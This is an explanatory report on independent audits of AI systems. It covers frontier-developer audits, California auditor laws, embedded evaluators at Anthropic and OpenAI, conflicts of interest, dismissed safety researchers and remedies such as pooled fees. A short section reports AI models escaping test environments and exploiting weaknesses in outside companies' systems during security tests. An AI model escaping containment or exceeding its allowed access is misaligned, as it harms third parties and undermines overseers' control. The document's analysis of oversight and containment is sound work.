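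In 2024, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners about the law. They concluded that its unclear definitions of the tools and of an independent auditor had left auditors, vendors and employers to decide what it meant in practice. Employers also have the legal duty but often depend on their vendors for the data. An audit duty in a contract between companies should therefore name the systems it covers, require a statement from any firm that claims an exemption, and require vendors to supply the necessary records.

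### Audits of frontier developers

Outside evaluators also examine the developers of the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. They do not check contracts between the companies that use those models. But many chains of companies depend on the same few developers, and the dispute over who should audit these developers has produced unusually detailed information about auditors' working conditions.

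Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote audits of frontier AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for these audits. At level 1, which matches the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on the developer's information and can mainly comment on particular systems. At level 2, the auditor sees more confidential material, relies less on the developer's statements and considers risks across the whole company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the developer. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, this level is meant to be enough to support international treaties.

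Brundage and colleagues also recommend that an audit's conclusion expire once its assumptions no longer hold. An auditor of the server purchase could state that the conclusion expires if either company changes its agent's model. The proposal to let several specialist bodies share an audit would also suit chains, because few accounting firms can test a language model and few AI laboratories know how to audit a contract.

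#### Laws and voluntary commitments

California has passed two laws about auditors. SB 813, which became law on 9 September 2026 according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), creates a framework for independent verification organisations. The state must start certifying them by 1 January 2028, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and transparency. The laws mainly determine who is fit to audit, and do not by themselves require every developer to hire an auditor.

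Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts whether California should go further, and the state published their report in November 2026. The report recommends that the state set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that auditors would need a licence, which the state could revoke if they lost their independence or expertise. They would also have to give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The recommendations are not binding unless the legislature adopts them. The report concentrates on catastrophic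 risks, so it would not cover an ordinary dispute about a purchasing agent.

Six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. They promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

#### Evaluators inside the developers

Earlier that month, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic described access comparable to an employee's, including watching models during training and speaking directly to staff. It acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what such evaluators should see or how they should report.

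On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four research organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the organisations will receive some of the internal resources that OpenAI's researchers use, such as source code and training data, depending on the assessment. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and states that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

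Critics told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors could not read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors and their planned work but concludes that the programme does not fulfil Altman's promise, a view that fits the evidence.

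### When a test harms somebody else

An audit can harm companies that are not involved in it. In 2026, AI models entered the systems of outside companies during security tests involving Irregular, a contractor that evaluates AI models. California's governor refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms.

Tests of purchasing agents are usually less dangerous than tests of hacking ability, but they can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose an auditor connects a buyer's agent to a supplier's test system that still has a live connection to a logistics firm. A fictitious order for 5,000 servers could lead the firm to turn away real customers to free up lorries. The firm never agreed to the test and may not learn why the order disappeared.

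Before a test, the auditor should block every outgoing connection that the test does not need, replace outside firms with simulated ones and confirm that both measures work. Someone must watch the test and be able to stop it. The agreement should state who will warn and compensate an outsider if something escapes. Otherwise the auditor, the companies and the contractor that built the test environment can each blame the others.

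### The dispute over independence

#### Payment and choice of auditor

An auditor that depends on a company for its next contract has a reason to be lenient, and other business ties can deepen this conflict. Anthropic, for example, pays Accenture directly for safety evaluation, and Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to encourage companies to adopt Anthropic's AI tools. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that on the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter arguing that evaluators should not have other significant commercial business with frontier developers. Accenture appears to fall short of that standard, though this does not show that its findings will be wrong.

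An auditor that refuses payment still has a conflict of interest. METR takes no fees from AI companies, but it has disclosed that access to unreleased models and free computing power give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. The Next Web reports that METR used about $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. A METR employee told California legislators that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the AI labs.

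Critics often compare AI auditors to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and a bank that disliked one agency's rating could hire a more lenient one. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, points out that the agencies already had government certification. An agency that insisted on strict ratings would have lost customers at once, while the penalties for lax ratings came years later and were too small to threaten an agency's survival. Scholl expects licensed AI auditors to compete on speed and cost in the same way.

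Supporters of licensed verifiers reply that the government would set the safety outcomes and withdraw the licence of any verifier that failed to ensure them. Andrew Freedman, who leads the non-profit Fathom, argues that this would keep technical findings separate from political decisions. Verifiers would also have an incentive to invent better tests. In an older version of the idea, by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, verifiers could penalise a developer without ending the relationship. Hadfield later served on California's expert group, and Clark co-founded Anthropic.

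The threat to withdraw a licence probably works better the sooner errors become visible. A regulator can check an auditor's claim that 98 per cent of a company's orders match the approved terms by testing another sample the next month. But if the auditor wrongly certifies that a disaster is extremely unlikely, the mistake may stay hidden for years, as happened with the loans. The comparison with rating agencies is therefore strongest for rare, severe failures.

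In an audit between two companies, the buyer and the supplier often have opposing interests, so each has a reason to object if the auditor favours the other. But they may share an interest in ignoring harm to outsiders, such as another supplier that the compliance service wrongly rejected.

#### Access and time

A company that controls an auditor's access can influence the result even if it doesn't edit the report. OpenAI must approve the Transluce employees who work on its premises, although it can screen them only for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It also decides whether to grant requests for more access. Apollo Research will spend four months inside OpenAI, but OpenAI selects the employees it can interview, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. If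 other employees approach Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

Short deadlines can restrict auditors just as much. SecureBio, which tests what models can do in biology, agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model in five business days and received four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio narrowed its assessment in response. It disclosed all of this, which at least lets readers judge how much weight to give its findings.

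#### Control over publication

An auditor's findings can be as sensitive as the records behind them, especially if they reveal an unfixed security hole. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) explains that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. But a company could also use confidentiality to hide an embarrassing result.

The terms that Transluce accepted both limit and protect its independence. OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce keeps editorial control over the rest, can state whether the restrictions affected its conclusions, and will report which access requests OpenAI refused. The complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can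 act on them, but customers still have to trust that committee.

An opinion column in Financial Express reasonably proposes that the company be allowed to correct facts, add evidence and identify security risks, while the auditor controls the conclusions. An independent security expert would decide what to withhold, and the public version of the audit would note that a disagreement exists.

#### Liability

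An auditor takes more care if it has to pay for its mistakes. But auditors commonly limit their liability by contract, and outsiders who relied on a report may have no claim. Scholl notes that accountants for the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a fine of only $745,000. Under the Fathom proposal, a certified developer would gain partial protection from some kinds of liability. Lax certification could then leave an injured person with a weaker claim against the developer and none against the auditor.

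If the auditor's liability has no limit, few firms will accept the work, and those that do will charge heavily. Two companies could cap the liability at a multiple of the fee, except for deliberate or reckless errors. Their contract should state that a favourable audit does not excuse a breach.

### The dismissed OpenAI employees

Auditors depend on employees who know where to look and feel safe talking to them. In October 2026, a dispute at OpenAI raised doubts about whether auditors can count on such employees. OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for the outside investigators.

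The three say OpenAI's reasons were pretexts. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni wrote that the company had told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing any intellectual property. Korbak said OpenAI had dismissed him over how he communicated with METR but had given him no details and nothing in writing. Wang said the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said she had once needed this access for work and could not get the IT staff to remove it.

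OpenAI denies punishing anyone for raising concerns. It said an investigation had found repeated violations of its rules on sensitive information, and that the violations went beyond the employees' work with an outside evaluator. In a statement that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces, it described a breach of trust more serious than the employees' open letter suggested. It also said it agreed with the letter's recommendations and remained committed to outside assessments.

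The public evidence does not show which account is right. Companies need to protect confidential information and could legitimately dismiss someone who leaked it. But employees who are unsure what they may tell an auditor will probably say less, whatever the reason for these dismissals. An audit agreement can reduce that uncertainty by listing what staff may discuss, giving them a confidential way to reach the auditor, and requiring the company to give written reasons if it disciplines someone who took part.

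### Remedies

The best evidence on how to make auditors more independent comes from pollution control. In 2013, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan reported a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The researchers randomly selected a group of plants, assigned auditors to them at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. In the second year, they also rewarded accuracy. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution.

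The experiment tested these measures together, so it cannot show which one mattered most. Pollution is also easier to recheck than the quality of an AI agent's judgement. Still, a second auditor could verify the first auditor's count of unauthorised orders, and similar measures might work for that.

With pooled fees, an auditor's income no longer depends directly on satisfying one company. If 40 companies on a marketplace each paid $25,000 a year, the pool could fund 20 audits at $50,000 each. Anthropic favours pooled or government funding in the long run. Pooling achieves less if each company can still choose its auditor, because lenient auditors will still attract more work. California's experts also suggest a surcharge on audit fees, but it would pay for public computing facilities, not auditors.

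Random assignment prevents companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. California's experts recommend that the state consider assigning auditors itself. Scholl objects that this would remove the competition that is supposed to produce better tests. The assigning body could preserve some competition by giving more work to auditors whose findings hold up when rechecked. It would also have to exclude auditors who work for a competitor or lack the right skills, which could leave few to draw from in a small market.

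Accreditation can exclude incompetent auditors and enforce conflict-of-interest rules. Brundage and colleagues also propose a body to supervise the auditors, like the one that oversees auditors of listed companies in the United States. The rating agencies show that official approval is not enough when customers can choose and pay the agency that rates them. Accreditation is most useful when combined with inspections of the auditors' work.

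**Insurers that require audits** have a reason to want accurate ones, because they pay for the errors an audit misses. Suppose an audit lowers the yearly chance of a $1 million loss from 10 to 4 per cent. The insurer's expected claims fall by $60,000, so it could profitably contribute to a $40,000 audit. Brundage expects insurers to drive demand for audits before governments do. But an insurer cares mainly about losses it has to cover, and a wrongly rejected supplier with no legal claim costs it nothing. An insurer that also writes the audit standard, as AIUC does, may want a strict standard to reduce claims or an easy one to attract customers.

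A joint appointment is probably the most practical choice for most chains between two companies. The companies would hire one auditor for a fixed term, share the fee and agree that neither could dismiss the auditor alone. The auditor would disclose any other work for either company or their AI vendors and send the same report to both. Random assignment and pooled fees make more sense on a marketplace, which has enough members to fund them, or when the people at risk have no say in the contract. In those cases, someone other than the contracting companies should choose the auditor, and the people affected should be able to complain directly to the auditor.
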